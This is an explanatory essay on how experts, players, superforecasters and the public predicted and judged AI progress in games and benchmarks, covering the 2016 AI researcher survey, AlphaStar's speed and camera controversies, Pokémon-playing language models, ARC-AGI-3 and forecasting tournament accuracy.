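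Researchers have held contests for Angry Birds programs since at least 2012. The Leader's *In the wild world of Angry Birds, man triumphs over machine* describes an early one in Sydney, where 16 contestants had five weeks to build a program and the human players won. The organiser, Jochen Renz, contrasted the game with chess, which is clearly defined, whereas "in Angry Birds you have no idea what will happen". A chess program can calculate the exact position after each move, but an Angry Birds program has to predict how a tower will collapse from what it sees on the screen, and a small error can mean that a pig survives. According to *The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition* (2018), on the sixth contest in the series, a good program must combine vision, reasoning, planning and learning.

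The survey didn't ask respondents why they thought this would be easy. They may have judged it by how easy it is for people, the mistake Moravec described. They may also have assumed that a laboratory like DeepMind would take it on.

No program seems to have beaten the best human players at new Angry Birds levels. The Angry Birds AI contest attracted mainly small teams, such as one at the University of Bamberg in Germany that has entered many versions of its program. Grace noticed in 2020 that the contest's website was citing her survey as pressure to do better. *DeepPHY* (2025) used 34 levels from the game's first chapter to test how well image-processing AI models reason about physics. Those levels are old and many players have published solutions, so even a perfect score would not settle the forecast.

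No leading laboratory seems to have made a serious public attempt at two other game milestones: beating the best StarCraft 2 players using video of the screen, and building a champion Go program that learns from only 50,000 games. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached StarCraft 2's top league in 2019, but it received information from the game's software instead of video. DeepMind's later Go programs still played millions of games against themselves. The Atari milestone allows 20 minutes of practice. Researchers have worked on a similar task, but their usual benchmark allows about two hours.

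By contrast, large, well-funded teams worked on poker, the main Atari benchmark and programming, and AI reached all three milestones on time or early. A game that nobody worked on looks the same in the record as one that was too hard. The definition of "feasible" was meant to cover what AI could do whether or not anyone tried, but this also means that a forecast can't be checked if nobody worked on the game.

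The forecasts for mid-2026 can now be scored, but the result depends heavily on whether a task can count as feasible when nobody has demonstrated it. For six tasks in the table (poker, Python, the main Atari task, Angry Birds, StarCraft and Go), the median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.32 if the last three count as unmet, which is worse than forecasting 50% every time. If a leading laboratory could have mastered Angry Birds and StarCraft within a year, those two count as feasible and the average falls to 0.12, which is very good. Given AI's progress since 2016, the second reading is probably closer to the truth, at least for Angry Birds, but nobody has demonstrated it.

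The milestone on unfamiliar games is also hard to check, in this case because nobody seems to have run the test it describes. A program had to play a randomly chosen computer game about as well as a human novice after playing it for less than ten minutes. One of the closest tests is ARC-AGI-3, in which AI systems must work out how to play reasoning games they have never seen. In August 2025 the best entry in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* scored 12.58%, completing 18 levels across three games. That result is more than a year old and covers only a few games, so it doesn't show whether AI had met the milestone by mid-2026.

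### What the later surveys changed

In a 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried to remove the ambiguity about effort by asking when each milestone would be "achieved and made public" instead of when it would be feasible. This makes the forecasts easier to check, but respondents have to predict both what laboratories can do and what they will choose to work on.

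Grace's own team kept the old definition in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a near-exact repeat of the 2016 survey. It drew 738 respondents, few of whom had answered in 2016, and kept all the milestones, including those that AI had already met. Respondents expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, eight years after Pluribus, and to write simple Python code in 2025. They again expected AI to master Angry Birds first, this time in 2024.

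Alexander judged the 2022 forecasts much worse than the first set. Nine milestones arrived earlier than respondents expected and none arrived later, but none could have been late yet, because he was writing in June 2023 and all the predicted dates were 2024 or after. Even so, five of the nine, he says, came with ChatGPT, three months after the survey closed, though respondents had expected them to take four to ten years.

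Here too, the assessment depends on how the tasks were worded. Two of those five tasks required a system to find answers on the internet and do better than an expert who also had internet access. ChatGPT could not search the web when it came out, and it often made up facts. Some respondents may also have thought that Pluribus hadn't met the poker milestone, for the reasons the poker players gave. Strict readings could explain part of the respondents' apparent ignorance of recent progress, but they probably don't explain the forecast of a three-year wait for Python code that programmers were already getting from AI tools.

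*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers from six publication venues. They expected 21 of the 32 original tasks to be achieved sooner than the 2022 respondents had, and the average date moved one year earlier. But of the 18 tasks that the paper compares with the 2016 survey, 15 still had later dates than in 2016. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025, Grace wrote that she had run the survey again in 2024 and that its results were coming soon. She advised treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

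### Whether the researchers held a forecast at all

A researcher who believes a task has a 50% chance of being feasible in ten years should answer "ten years" if asked when the chance will reach 50%, and "50%" if asked for the chance in ten years. Respondents were randomly assigned one of these two kinds of question, so the answers from the two halves of the survey should have agreed apart from random variation.

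Asking for dates and asking for probabilities often produced different forecasts. For Go with a human amount of practice, the half of respondents who gave dates put a 50% chance at eight and a half years, while the half who gave probabilities put the chance at only 25% within 20 years. This is why the combined forecast for Go, 2034, is much later than the 2024 in the next column. About 20 people answered each version, so some of the gap may be luck. Levermore compared ten tasks and found that asking for probabilities produced a later forecast for five, an earlier one for two and the same one for three.

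The effect is clearer on the survey's main question, about when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which more people answered. After adjusting for where respondents had studied and how senior they were, those who gave dates expected a wait about 29% shorter than those who gave probabilities (p = 0.04). The difference was larger in the 2023 survey, with expected waits of 17 and 34 years respectively.

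Asking about jobs instead of tasks made an even bigger difference. In 2016 the combined forecast was 45 years until machines could outperform people at every task, but 122 years until they could do every occupation. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the second date should not be later than the first. The people asked about jobs had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. That probably made them think of obstacles that the other group didn't. If a few preliminary questions can add 77 years to an answer, most respondents can't have had a settled date in mind.

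Alexander suspects that many respondents made up an answer, choosing a number of years that sounded hard or easy enough. The milestone forecasts fit this explanation. Among respondents who gave dates, the median wait for a 50% chance was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks, including writing Python code, playing every Atari game, assembling any Lego set and composing a hit song. Between 2016 and 2022, the median expected date moved three years later, rather than the six it would have moved if respondents had simply repeated the same number of years.

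Some of their answers contained information, since shuffling them at random made them less accurate. They knew that poker was close and that a best-selling novel was further off. For tasks in between, "ten years" may have meant little more than "not soon, but possible", in which case its accuracy depended on when they were asked. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that to turn such answers into one curve, analysts must also decide what kind of curve to fit to each person's answers and how to combine the curves.

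The wording of the questions affected the researchers' forecasts despite their expertise. Before the survey, AI Impacts tried many of the same questions on people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Like the researchers, these people mostly gave later forecasts when asked for probabilities instead of dates.

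## How players and audiences judge game AI

The researchers in the 2016 survey made predictions about programs nobody had built yet. Players and spectators judge programs they can watch, but they see only the moves and have to guess what produces them. In this section, developers are people who design games or build game-playing systems, and non-developers are players and spectators, including professional players.

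### Tougher enemies seem smarter

Halo is a 2001 shooting game in which the player fights groups of aliens. Butcher and Griesemer's 2002 Game Developers Conference talk, *The Illusion of Intelligence*, described how the studio Bungie designed these enemies and tested them on players. In a typical test, 25 to 35 people who had never played Halo and were not keen gamers played for an hour and then filled in a survey. One slide compares the answers from a test with weak enemies to those from a test with tough ones.

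| Testers' answer | Weak enemies | Tough enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Too easy | 36% | 0% |
| About right | 52% | 92% |
| Too hard | 12% | 7% |
| Not intelligent | 20% | 0% |
| Somewhat intelligent | 72% | 57% |
| Very intelligent | 8% | 43% |

The percentages for weak enemies are all multiples of four, which fits a group of 25 testers, and those for tough enemies roughly fit a group of 28. If those were the group sizes, 2 of 25 testers called the weak enemies very intelligent, and 12 of 28 said the same of the tough ones. A gap that large would occur by chance only about once in 200 tries.

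People often retell this as an experiment in which Bungie changed only the enemies' health. The slide's heading, "Lifespan", suggests that health was the main difference, but the slides don't show whether the enemies' code stayed the same between tests, so some of the gap could come from other improvements.

Extra health could make an enemy seem smarter, partly by letting players see more of what it does. Halo's Elites, the aliens' leaders, take cover when they are hurt, but an Elite that dies at once has no time to do so. The game designer Robert Hale made this argument in a 2009 blog post, *7 Ways to Make Your AI Smarter*, and PopMatters' *A Good A.I. Trick* reports that testers thought more highly of an AI when they could watch it do things.

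Players may instead judge intelligence by results, and assume that an enemy who is hard to beat must be clever. *Illuminating the Space of Enemies Through MAP-Elites* (2022) offers some support for this. In the study, 75 players answered questions about enemies that an algorithm had generated for a small adventure game. They were more likely to think that a person had designed the enemies if the difficulty was medium or high. But harder enemies may also have survived longer, so this study doesn't separate the two explanations either. A better test would make the enemies' weapons more powerful without changing their health.

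### What players miss and what they imagine

Bungie's designers overestimated how much of the enemies' behavior players would notice in Halo. Grunts, the game's weakest aliens, run away when the Elite leading them dies. At first, no testers noticed. The designers then made every Grunt flee every time, waving its arms and screaming, and had one of them shout "Leader dead, run away!" half the time. Even then, the designers guessed that fewer than a third of players connected the Grunts' flight to the Elite's death.

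Testers also mistook a humanlike feature of the enemies for a bug. In early versions, the enemies paused briefly between seeing the player and recognising them as hostile, which gave the player time to attack first or retreat. Testers said the pause made the AI look dumb, so Bungie removed it. The enemies then reacted faster than a person could, which made them look smarter.

Players can also see intelligence that isn't there. In the university lecture *Video Game AI*, Sturtevant quotes a player of the 2005 shooter F.E.A.R. who was impressed that enemy soldiers gave each other orders and then carried them out. In fact, the program first decided where the soldiers would go, then picked a line of dialogue to match. Hale gives a similar example from Half-Life, in which a soldier shouts "Flank left!" and runs out of cover. Without the shout, the player would think the soldier was stupid to leave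 cover.

Players' expectations also affect their judgments. Hale thought human-shaped enemies were the hardest to get right because players know how people behave but not how an alien is supposed to act. *Navigates Like Me* (2023) examined how people decide whether a person or an AI is controlling a game character. The judges paid attention to things like smooth movement and bumping into walls, but the paper notes that their beliefs about AI may have affected which of these they associated with a machine.

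Bungie's designers didn't claim to have built intelligent enemies, and joked in the introduction to *The Illusion of Intelligence* that they didn't know how to do that but it sounded really hard. In StarCraft, the developers did claim that their program made good decisions, and many players disagreed.

### StarCraft forecasts before AlphaStar

In StarCraft and its sequel StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds bases and commands an army, all in real time. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings, so they have to scout to find out what their opponent is doing.

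While AlphaGo was beating Lee Sedol in March 2016, reporters asked StarCraft champions whether AI would beat them next. *Flash on DeepMind* (Waxangel, 2016), a post on the fan site Team Liquid, quotes the champion Flash as saying, "I think I can win." BoxeR, another famous player, said that no amount of data would bring an AI to professional level. HEXUS reported that Kim Kyung-joong, a computer engineering professor at Sejong University in Seoul, thought an AI win over professionals was several years away.

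A year later, MIT Technology Review's *StarCraft pros are ready to battle AI* quoted two more players on the question. Byun Hyun Woo, the reigning StarCraft II world champion, then 24, didn't think an AI could beat a professional, "at least not in my lifetime". He argued that Go players can see the whole board, while StarCraft players have to react to things they can't see coming and plan both minutes and seconds ahead. Lee Jaedong, who had recently retired, was less sure, because machines never tire and can give commands much faster than people. Dave Churchill, a computer scientist who ran a contest for StarCraft programs, estimated that it would take five to ten years. He said that a month before AlphaGo, most Go experts would have given the same estimate for Go.

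A match soon seemed to support the sceptics. On 31 October 2017, the professional StarCraft player Song Byung-gu beat four programs 4–0 at Sejong University. One of the programs came from Facebook, according to BBC News' *Human trounces AI bots at StarCraft video game*. *Humans still reign supreme in StarCraft gaming* (Tyson, 2017) reports that Song needed only 27 minutes in total, although nobody had limited the programs to human speed. The Korea Times headlined its report *AI still has long way to go*.

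Less than 14 months later, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals at StarCraft II. Churchill's range of 2022 to 2027 was 4 to 9 years too late, while Kim's "several years" was too vague to be clearly wrong. The players made the worst forecasts, though they had a reason to sound confident in public. Byun understood the game far better than Churchill, but he had no special knowledge of how quickly programs were improving.

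### AlphaStar's ten wins and one loss

AlphaStar was a neural network that learned to play StarCraft II, first from recordings of human games and then by playing against other versions of itself. In secret matches in December 2018, it beat Dario Wünsch, known as TLO, and Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, 5–0 each. TLO played as the Protoss, one of the game's three races, which was not his usual one. DeepMind announced the results on 24 January 2019, and MaNa beat a new version of AlphaStar live the same day, making the overall score 10–1 to AlphaStar.

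Players immediately objected that AlphaStar had been too fast. DeepMind's January announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), gave averages of 277 actions per minute for AlphaStar, 390 for the player MaNa and 678 for the player TLO. It attributed AlphaStar's wins to better decisions rather than faster clicking or reactions. Five days later, DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure was high because he used rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of useful actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

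Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, looked at what each player was doing when acting fastest. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar's fastest five seconds came to 495 actions per minute and MaNa's to 615, which looks fair only if the usefulness of the actions is ignored. MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building, which achieved very little. AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, where it moved units individually, picked out the weakest targets and made no misclicks.

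Average actions per minute don't show how fast AlphaStar could act in a fight. DeepMind had limited it to 300 actions over any minute but allowed up to 50 in any five seconds, so it could act slowly for most of a minute and save actions for a fight. Korzekwa looked at recordings of 15 games between human professionals and found that their peaks in combat were usually between 200 and 350 actions per minute. He wasn't confident that any of them had truly exceeded 450 in combat. In each of its wins against MaNa, AlphaStar acted at a rate of almost 500 actions per minute or more for five seconds.

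Nobody invented this objection to explain away the defeat. Lee Jaedong had wanted a limit on the machine's speed in 2017, and some experts agreed with him. Fans had also discussed the issue in a Team Liquid thread titled *BoxeR*, which began in March 2016. One wrote that without a limit the whole experiment would be useless, and others later discussed the limit of 180 actions per minute that DeepMind had used in earlier research. (Byun disagreed, since he wanted to face the best machine possible.)

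The objection was also largely sound. Korzekwa thought AlphaStar probably won through speed, but he found this harder to settle than most critics assumed. Speed alone can't explain the wins, because the programs that lost to Song in 2017 had no human speed limit either. AlphaStar also had to choose the right fights and build the right units for its fast control to win battles.

### The camera

A human player sees one part of the map at a time and has to move the game's camera to see the rest. In its first ten games, AlphaStar received a list of all the units it was allowed to know about, anywhere on the map, so it could fight on several fronts without switching its view between them.

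The AlphaStar version that lost to MaNa had to move a camera. In *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a discussion on Team Liquid, one fan suggested it would be fairer to report two results, 10–0 without the camera limit and 0–1 with it. The 2016 survey had already applied the same idea more strictly, specifying a program that saw only video of the screen.

The loss alone doesn't show how much the camera mattered, because the new version had also trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that had beaten MaNa. In DeepMind's internal ratings, a version with the camera was almost as strong as one without it. MaNa won by repeatedly harassing the program's base in a way it couldn't counter. Korzekwa suspected that the camera and the shorter training were the main reasons for the loss, but he couldn't rule out that the earlier versions had the same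 weakness. Byun was wrong that professionals would keep winning, but his plan to beat an AI with "irregular and unconventional playing tactics" did anticipate how a professional might win.

### New rules, a different result

DeepMind changed the conditions with help from TLO. AlphaStar now always used a camera and was limited to 22 actions in five seconds, down from 50. From July 2019 it played anonymously on the game's European servers against players who had agreed to possibly face it. In October, alongside a paper in *Nature*, DeepMind announced that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players and had reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races (DeepMind).

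TLO said the new version of AlphaStar felt "very fair". MaNa thought the limits made the games compelling, but said he could still spot weaknesses as a professional. In September, Korzekwa had looked at recordings of games that players believed were against AlphaStar. In them, the program sometimes trapped its own units behind its own buildings, or kept using a plan that was failing. He estimated that it was winning most of its games against other Grandmasters, but probably wouldn't have been the favourite in a rematch with TLO.

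AlphaStar's October result answered the main objections, but it was a weaker claim than the January one because Grandmaster covers the top 200 players in a region, not the best players in the world. AlphaStar seems to have become less dominant under the tighter limits, as the critics would have expected. But the limits may not be the only reason, since the new agents had also trained differently and played more races.

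There may be no perfectly fair way to limit a game-playing program. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (2025) explains that designers have to decide separately how well a program should see, hear, react and divide its attention, and that each limit can make it play worse. One fan predicted in January 2019 that people would keep finding faults until a robot sat at a keyboard and used a mouse. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* joked that even if AlphaStar used a virtual mouse, he could complain that his own eyes can't take in the whole screen at once. The two main objections in January were more specific, and DeepMind could address both by changing the rules.

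OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, prompted a similar argument, but its losses came before its win. It lost two matches against professionals at the game's world championship in August 2018. In April 2019 it beat OG, the team that had won that championship, by two games to none. It could play with only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, which critics saw as a weakness of the result. OpenAI had announced restrictions of this kind before the 2018 matches, so this objection wasn't new either. The restriction was a good reason to doubt that the system had mastered all of Dota 2, but not to doubt that it could beat champions at the version both sides had agreed to play.

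### Pokémon and the harness

Language models were much less impressive when they started playing video games. In 2025 people watched live streams of them playing Pokémon Red and Pokémon Blue, two nearly identical games in which the player catches and trains monsters, earns eight badges and then defeats a final group of opponents. Children finish these games, and players have unlimited time for each move. That spring, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had never got past the third badge and was back in Mt. Moon, a cave near the start of the game, according to TechRadar's *I'm a massive Pokémon fan and now I'm obsessed with AI models*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro already had all eight badges.

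*Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon* notes that both models were bad at reading the game's screen and needed help to keep track of what had happened long before. They couldn't reliably see where a cave's walls were or remember which tunnels they had tried. A person can do both, and would have to be very confused to wander around a cave for hours, so it is natural to conclude that a model that does this can't plan. Slow play was evidence of real weaknesses, but it didn't show whether the model was reasoning badly or reasoning sensibly from wrong information about where it was.

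The length of a run in hours is an even poorer guide. A model may spend a long time producing text before it presses a button, so a run can take days without using many moves. Gemini finished Pokémon Blue after 406 hours and OpenAI's GPT-5 finished its game in 6,470 steps, but these figures can't be compared because one is a length of time and the other is a count. Step counts also depend on whether one step is a single button press or a whole route across a town.

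The streams also used different harnesses, the software that feeds a model information and carries out its actions. When *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon* compared the two, Gemini was much further ahead, having taken about 68,000 actions in its current run to Claude's 215,000 or so. But Gemini's harness added detailed text labels to the screen and provided a text map of the places it had explored. The labels and map partly made up for Gemini's poor vision, and Claude had no such map.

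According to *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), the Gemini stream's information page, Claude had an automatic navigation tool, while Gemini had to plot each route itself or ask another copy of Gemini to do it. The page includes a request not to treat the stream as a benchmark or compare the two models directly. *Research Notes*, an anonymous account, describes running Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's o3 on Pokémon Red, starting with the same basic harness for all three. The writer expected the harness to matter but was surprised by how much it did.

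To separate the model's contribution from the harness's, researchers would need to run different models in the same harness and the same model in different harnesses. The streams made neither comparison, so they could show only that a particular model with a particular harness could finish the game, not that Gemini is better at planning or that the harness accounted for all of the success.

Anyone who concluded in early 2025 that language models couldn't finish Pokémon was wrong within months, though Claude took longer. *On Getting Unstuck* reports that Claude finished Pokémon Red after more than a year of attempts with successive models. Claude gradually got better at remembering things, judging where objects were and giving up on bad ideas, with some help from its harness, until it was just good enough to win. A viewer who checked only whether it had finished would have missed that the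 later models were improving throughout.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize tried to reduce the role of the harness in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 small games that come with no instructions. Players have to work out both the rules and the goal. At its launch on 25 March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored below 1%.

The scoring makes that gap look larger than a count of solved games would. It divides the number of actions a person needs by the number a system takes, then squares the result. If a person needs 10 actions and a system takes 100, the system scores (10/100)², or 1%, even though it finished the level. A score below 1% could therefore come from failing at nearly everything or from succeeding very slowly. Unlike the Pokémon streams, this benchmark counts slow play as weakness by definition.

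François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI-3, saw only two possible positions when it launched, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In his view, anyone who believes in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle any new task as people can, should expect such a system to solve the benchmark eventually, while everyone else must think that AI will always need human help with new tasks. The first position is a prediction with no date, so no result in any particular year could have proved it wrong.

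TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), a summary of an interview with ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop, reports that the organisation intended to release a new version of its test every year up to the fifth. This schedule suggests that it did not expect a version to last a decade, though it may also have wanted new versions for other reasons.

Extrapolating from the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, would have given a clearer forecast. The best score on that benchmark had risen from 3% to 77% in less than a year, so someone who expected the new one to follow the same course would have predicted around 75% by early 2027. This would have been a rough guess, because the new benchmark used games instead of still puzzles and its makers had designed it to resist the methods that worked on the old one.

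That guess would have been close. In November 2026, less than eight months after the launch, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize's results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The model scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, the first perfect score that ARC Prize had verified. A system that finished every level but used 20% more actions than a person on each would score about 69%, or (1/1.2)².

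A sceptic can object that the 100% score depended on the adapted setup. Chollet made this objection at the launch, arguing that if ordinary people can do a task without instructions, an AGI shouldn't need hand-made prompts or special help. By that standard, the relevant score is 70.3%.

The strength of the objection depends on what the adaptation did. It is stronger if the harness includes an explanation of how a kind of puzzle works, because working that out is part of the test. It is weaker if the harness only lets the model keep its own earlier notes, since people already have something similar. The standard setup is the better test of whether a model can succeed without help, but the adapted setup is more useful for finding out what someone could get the model to do.

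### The AI effect

People who work on AI often complain that once a machine can do something, others stop counting it as intelligence. This is known as the AI effect. The strong form of the claim is that people revise their standard whatever the machine does, so no result could satisfy them.

Chess is the standard example, and Douglas Hofstadter changed his mind about whether it requires thought, which fits the claim. Some reactions to AlphaStar look similar. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* argued that AlphaStar's superhuman control of units undermined the idea that it had out-thought its opponents. Yet many people had chosen StarCraft as a challenge because it seemed to require planning.

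Most of the specific objections in this section are poor evidence for the strong claim that people always refuse to credit machines with intelligence, because people had stated them before the results. Players had asked for a speed limit before AlphaStar existed, and Chollet had ruled out hand-made help before any model did well on his games. When DeepMind changed AlphaStar's rules, TLO accepted the new version as fair. The Halo testers are also evidence against the claim, since they called an alien very intelligent because it took longer to kill.

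A standard can also change for a good reason. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a program can plan in general. They expect a program that can plan to win at StarCraft 90% of the time, and one that can't to win 10% of the time. After a win, they should raise their estimate to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%. If they then learn that fast control of units lets a program without general planning win 60% of the time, the estimate falls to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. They still accept the result, but they have learned that winning is weaker evidence of planning than they had thought.

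Korzekwa concluded from AlphaStar that either AI can plan ahead, balance priorities and develop tactics that work, or some tasks that seem to need those abilities don't need much of them. Either possibility should have surprised Byun, who had thought that StarCraft needed long-term planning and that machines would not manage such planning in his lifetime.

Someone who revises their view in this way should also become less confident that a machine can't do the next task. If Go didn't require what people thought it did, StarCraft might not either. After AlphaGo, Byun explained why Go had been easier for a machine than it looked, but he didn't consider that StarCraft might also be easier than it looked.

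## Specialists, superforecasters and the public predict AI test scores

Byun's StarCraft forecast was worse than Churchill's, but two guesses about one game can't show whether specialists generally predict AI better than outsiders. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They reported that experts and non-experts gave similar dates, with 15 to 25 years away the most common answer in both groups.

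This comparison rested on a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the spreadsheet column Armstrong and Sotala had used to identify experts actually recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so an AI researcher who gave an argument instead could be counted as a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. Even a correct comparison would have shown only whether the groups gave similar dates, not which was right, because most of those dates were still in the future.

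Forecasts of test scores are easier to check because the result is a number and is usually available within a few years. The specialists in this section work on or study AI. They include economists and policy researchers as well as machine-learning researchers, so only some are developers. The non-developers are members of the public. The third group is superforecasters, most of whom earned the title by predicting geopolitical events.

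### Early misses on a maths test

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best AI scores on two benchmarks, MATH (competition maths problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects). According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely. That month Google's model Minerva scored about 50%.

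Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 were much closer. The best MATH score that year was 69.6%, and he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. The best MMLU score was 86.4%, and he had given a 66% chance to a score that low or lower. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that his forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, while superforecasters on another site, Hypermind, underestimated progress the most. This is only weak evidence that specialists forecast better, because Steinhardt was just one specialist and had already seen how badly the first round went.

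Forecasters don't always expect too little of AI. Open Philanthropy analyzed an earlier Metaculus tournament by checking where each result fell within the crowd's forecast. If the crowd had usually expected too little progress, most results would have fallen near the optimistic end. Across all the questions, the results were spread fairly evenly over the forecast range, with no sign of bias in either direction.

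### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better forecasts, ran the largest comparison of specialists and superforecasters, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, 169 participants answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers.

Both groups expected too little from AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results. QuALITY tests whether a model can answer questions about long passages. The last item is a gold medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students.

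| What happened | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' Brier score | Superforecasters' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| **Average** | 24.6% | 9.7% | 0.58 | 0.82 |

The institute measured accuracy with its own score. The Brier scores here are simpler and treat each result as an event that either happened or didn't. For the Olympiad, the specialists' score is (0.086 − 1)², or about 0.84, and the superforecasters' is (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, so both groups did badly, and the superforecasters did worse than the specialists.

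The Olympiad result was also narrow. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* notes that each company's model solved the first five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. If the models had scored one point less, the superforecasters' 2.3% would have looked excellent. But the superforecasters also underestimated the other three results, so the miss wasn't just bad luck with a threshold.

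The four forecasting failures are not independent, because better language models raise scores on all four tests. One mistaken belief about the pace of progress would have made every forecast wrong.

One such belief may have been that spending on AI training would grow slowly. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts of this spending with estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6 to 11% a year and the experts by 6 to 20%, whereas Epoch's estimate was 34 to 91%. Over three years, spending would rise to about 1.7 times its starting level at the experts' highest rate, and to between 2.4 and 7 times at Epoch's rates. Few AI specialists answered these questions, so the expert group included people from other fields.

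### A tie over all 38 questions

The specialists' lead on AI did not hold across all 38 questions, on which superforecasters and specialists answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

Climate technology helps explain the tie, because the specialists were more optimistic than the superforecasters about two technologies and their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with their respective forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million.

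The specialists may have done better on AI because people who work on a technology tend to expect more of it, which makes their forecasts more accurate when progress is fast and less accurate when it is slow. Or the AI specialists may have known something useful about language models, while the climate specialists had no comparable knowledge in their own field. Four related AI results and two climate results are too few to tell.

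The public did far worse than either group. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, which is like falling from the 50th percentile to the 3rd. The 38 questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy as well as AI, so this result doesn't show how well the public predicts AI in particular. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Someone who gives such an event a 15% chance gets a worse Brier score (0.0225) than someone who gives it 2% (0.0004), so a person who overestimates disasters could score badly without unusual views about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a summary of the full report, also gives only a single comparison for the public across all subjects.

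### Simple rules as rivals

The institute also compared the participants with two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either algorithm.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, because their errors partly cancelled out. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend.

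Part of the algorithms' success came from the choice of questions. Predicting no change works well for rare events that don't occur, and extending a trend works well for quantities that move slowly. AI test scores since 2022 fit neither case. Predicting no change would have been wrong for all four AI results in the table, and less accurate than the participants' forecasts. Extending a trend would have predicted a rise, but its accuracy would have depended on which scores the forecaster included. The MATH scores before Minerva suggested slow progress, and including Minerva's score would have made the trend much steeper.

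Levy's trend worked for chess because he had nearly 20 years of ratings on one scale. AI models often get nearly everything right on a benchmark within a few years, so forecasters have fewer points to fit a line to, and the line must bend as scores approach 100%. They still have to judge how steep the middle of the curve will be and when it will flatten.

### A self-selected group predicts 2025

A different group predicted AI benchmark scores much more accurately. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, asked its readers and followers to predict the state of AI at the end of that year, and 421 people took part. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, far earlier than the researchers in the 2016 survey predicted.

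Epoch AI published the results in an analysis written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The starting scores below include those of OpenAI's o3, which came out so close to the start of the survey that some respondents didn't take it into account.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
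| SWE-bench Verified (fixing reported problems in Python software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | −$14.4 billion |

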